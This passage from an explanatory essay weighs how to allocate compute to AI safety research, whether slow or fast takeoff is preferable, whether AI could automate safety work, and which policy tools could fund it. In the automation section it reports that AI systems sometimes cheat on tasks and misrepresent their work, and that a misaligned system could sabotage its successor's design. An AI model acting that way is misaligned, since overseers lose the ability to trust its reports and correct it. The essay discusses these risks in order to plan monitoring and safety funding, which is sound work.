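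In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research if customers' share of compute after the research ends would be above 63.5%, and loses more if their share would be lower. If the freed chips can't serve customers and customers' share stays at 45%, some of the compute should come from capability research.

Real companies may use a larger share of their compute for research than Gan's hypothetical company does. According to Gan, one leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip it released. However, that 73% can include safety work and other internal uses, so capability research may receive less.

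Gan also finds that safety compute should come early, relative to the compute that customers get. Knowledge gained at the start of a takeoff reduces the danger at every later stage.

In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the company spends the freed compute on early safety research, the chance falls to 51%. In a less dangerous scenario, the same change lowers it from 25% to 14%. Gan says these figures follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real ones. But if safety research works as well as it does in the model, it could reduce the danger considerably without slowing takeoff.

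### Hope for a slow takeoff, prepare for a fast one

A slower takeoff isn't automatically safer. Gan separates the risk of building a more capable system from the risk that accumulates each month people live with a dangerous one. Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the first risk, and it increases the second by making each stage last longer. If the monthly risk is 1%, a six-month delay adds about six percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the safety work done in that time removes more than that.

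Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the additional safety work done during a slow takeoff to be very valuable. Researchers working years in advance don't know what form the dangerous systems will take, so being able to study similar systems could make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the danger approaching, and the total amount of safety work might grow a hundredfold or more.

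Their third reason is that rivals would have time to catch up, so no single system would dominate. They aren't sure this would be better overall, but they think it would probably keep the balance of power closer to what it is now for a while. It would also make the world less vulnerable to the failure of any one system.

They conclude from this that when people can influence the speed of takeoff, they should generally try to make it slow. But they also conclude that safety researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, because many more people will join the work later if takeoff is slow.

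Suppose researchers will complete 100 safety projects before a fast takeoff or 10,000 before a slow one. One more project today adds 1% to the total in the fast case and 0.01% in the slow case. If a 1% increase is equally valuable in both cases, the project is worth 100 times as much in the fast case. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, preparing for it has about eleven times the expected value of preparing for a slow one.

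The advice fails if a fast takeoff would be too dangerous for any amount of early work to help. One author, replying to a reader, accepts that such considerations matter but thinks they call for only a modest adjustment, because nobody knows very well how hard the problem is.

The two aims can also conflict. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI that imitates the brain's structure, which would be hard to understand and control, and so a bad choice if takeoff will be fast. But such a system might also struggle to understand itself, and so improve itself more slowly. They conclude that someone deciding which technology to promote shouldn't just assume a fast takeoff, because the decision could affect its speed. They add that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build it.

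Sarma, by contrast, argues that a hard takeoff would be better than a soft one, provided that the first self-improving systems have the right values and keep them. A more intelligent system would act with more information, insight and skill, so the changes it made to the world would be less disruptive. A hard takeoff would therefore shorten the time people spend with AI that is powerful but clumsy.

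The argument is reasonable if an AI system meets that condition, but nobody can yet verify that one does. Sarma himself says that a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws. His argument is therefore a reason to stop holding AI back once researchers have solved the problem, but not to race before then.

### Could AI do the safety research?

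Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume that a fast takeoff leaves time for little safety work, but automated researchers could do much more in the same time. By the earlier estimate, one leading developer's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. Using 5% of that capacity for safety would be equivalent to a million safety researchers, compared with about 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

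Some early evidence suggests that AI can do this kind of research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, without human help, have found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. They cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an April 2026 study that Leike co-wrote. "Weak-to-strong" means using a weaker model to supervise or train a stronger one, which Leike's old team tested in its published experiments.

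One success on one problem doesn't show that AI could do most safety research. Some of that research has no quick way to score an attempt. For example, nobody can safely test whether a model would still behave well if it had the power to take control. Automation might therefore produce rapid progress on the measurable parts of safety and little on the rest.

People would also have to trust the AI systems doing the research. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. A system with the wrong goals could sabotage the design of its successor. If people checked every result themselves, the research could go no faster than they could check it. If another AI system did the checking, people would need a reason to trust that system too.

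Researchers preparing for a fast takeoff could therefore work now on ways to check automated safety research, such as tests that contain deliberate errors or monitors that catch sabotage, rather than try to solve every problem in advance. A small amount of that work could make a million automated researchers useful. Companies would still have to give those automated researchers chips during a takeoff, when capability research would bring its largest rewards.

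### Ways to pay for it

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with compute allocations, tax incentives, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet. They mention these measures only briefly and don't assess how well each would work. The unclear distinction between safety and capability research is a bigger problem for some of these measures than for others.

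| Tool | How it would work | Where it suits safety research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | A government provides chips for safety work, or requires companies to reserve a share | Experiments on large models | Companies may count capability work as safety |
| Tax incentive | A company pays less tax if it does safety research | Work inside companies | It may reward relabelling, or work the company would have done anyway |
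| Prize | A funder pays whoever first passes a stated test | Problems with a clear test, such as detecting planted sabotage | Teams must pay their own costs until they win |
| Advance market commitment | A buyer promises to purchase a product that meets a specification | Equipment for checking how data centres use their chips | Nobody can write a specification for "aligned AI" |
| Grant | A funder pays a team before it has results | Open-ended research and training | Funders need skilled staff to choose projects |

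A tax incentive is probably the weakest tool on its own. A company could claim it for making its chatbot more obedient, which it would do anyway to please customers. The tax authority would have to decide whether that counted as safety research while knowing far less about the work than the company did.

Prizes and purchase commitments avoid this dispute because the funder pays for a result. They would suit the devices that inspectors would need to verify an international agreement. Few companies will build these devices without an agreement, because they would have no buyer. Several governments could create a market before an agreement exists by promising to buy a working device.

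Grants are more useful for research whose results nobody can specify in advance. But Coefficient Giving has been short of staff to find and judge projects, so doubling its budget wouldn't immediately double the amount of good research. Grants also buy little access to the newest models, which companies control.

A required share of compute could address the shortage that Superalignment faced, and it is the only one of these tools that could directly slow a takeoff. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for both customers and transparent safety research. Cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one, but it is harder to tell whether a training job is for safety. If the safety research were published, outsiders could judge whether it was really about safety, but rivals could also use any part of it that improved capability.

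The rule can be adopted before researchers know which kinds of safety work are most productive. In Gan's tests, committing to a constant share early had little downside, unless safety work also advanced capability. The unclear boundary between safety and capability work therefore makes the rule harder to design as well as to enforce.

Governments would also need a way to pay for any grants, prizes or chips they provided. Gan notes that Charles Jones, whose growth equation most of these forecasts use, has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A 1% levy on the four large companies' capital spending would raise about $7 billion a year, roughly seven times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A levy that small would hardly change how many chips the companies bought, so nearly all of its effect would come from the research it funded.
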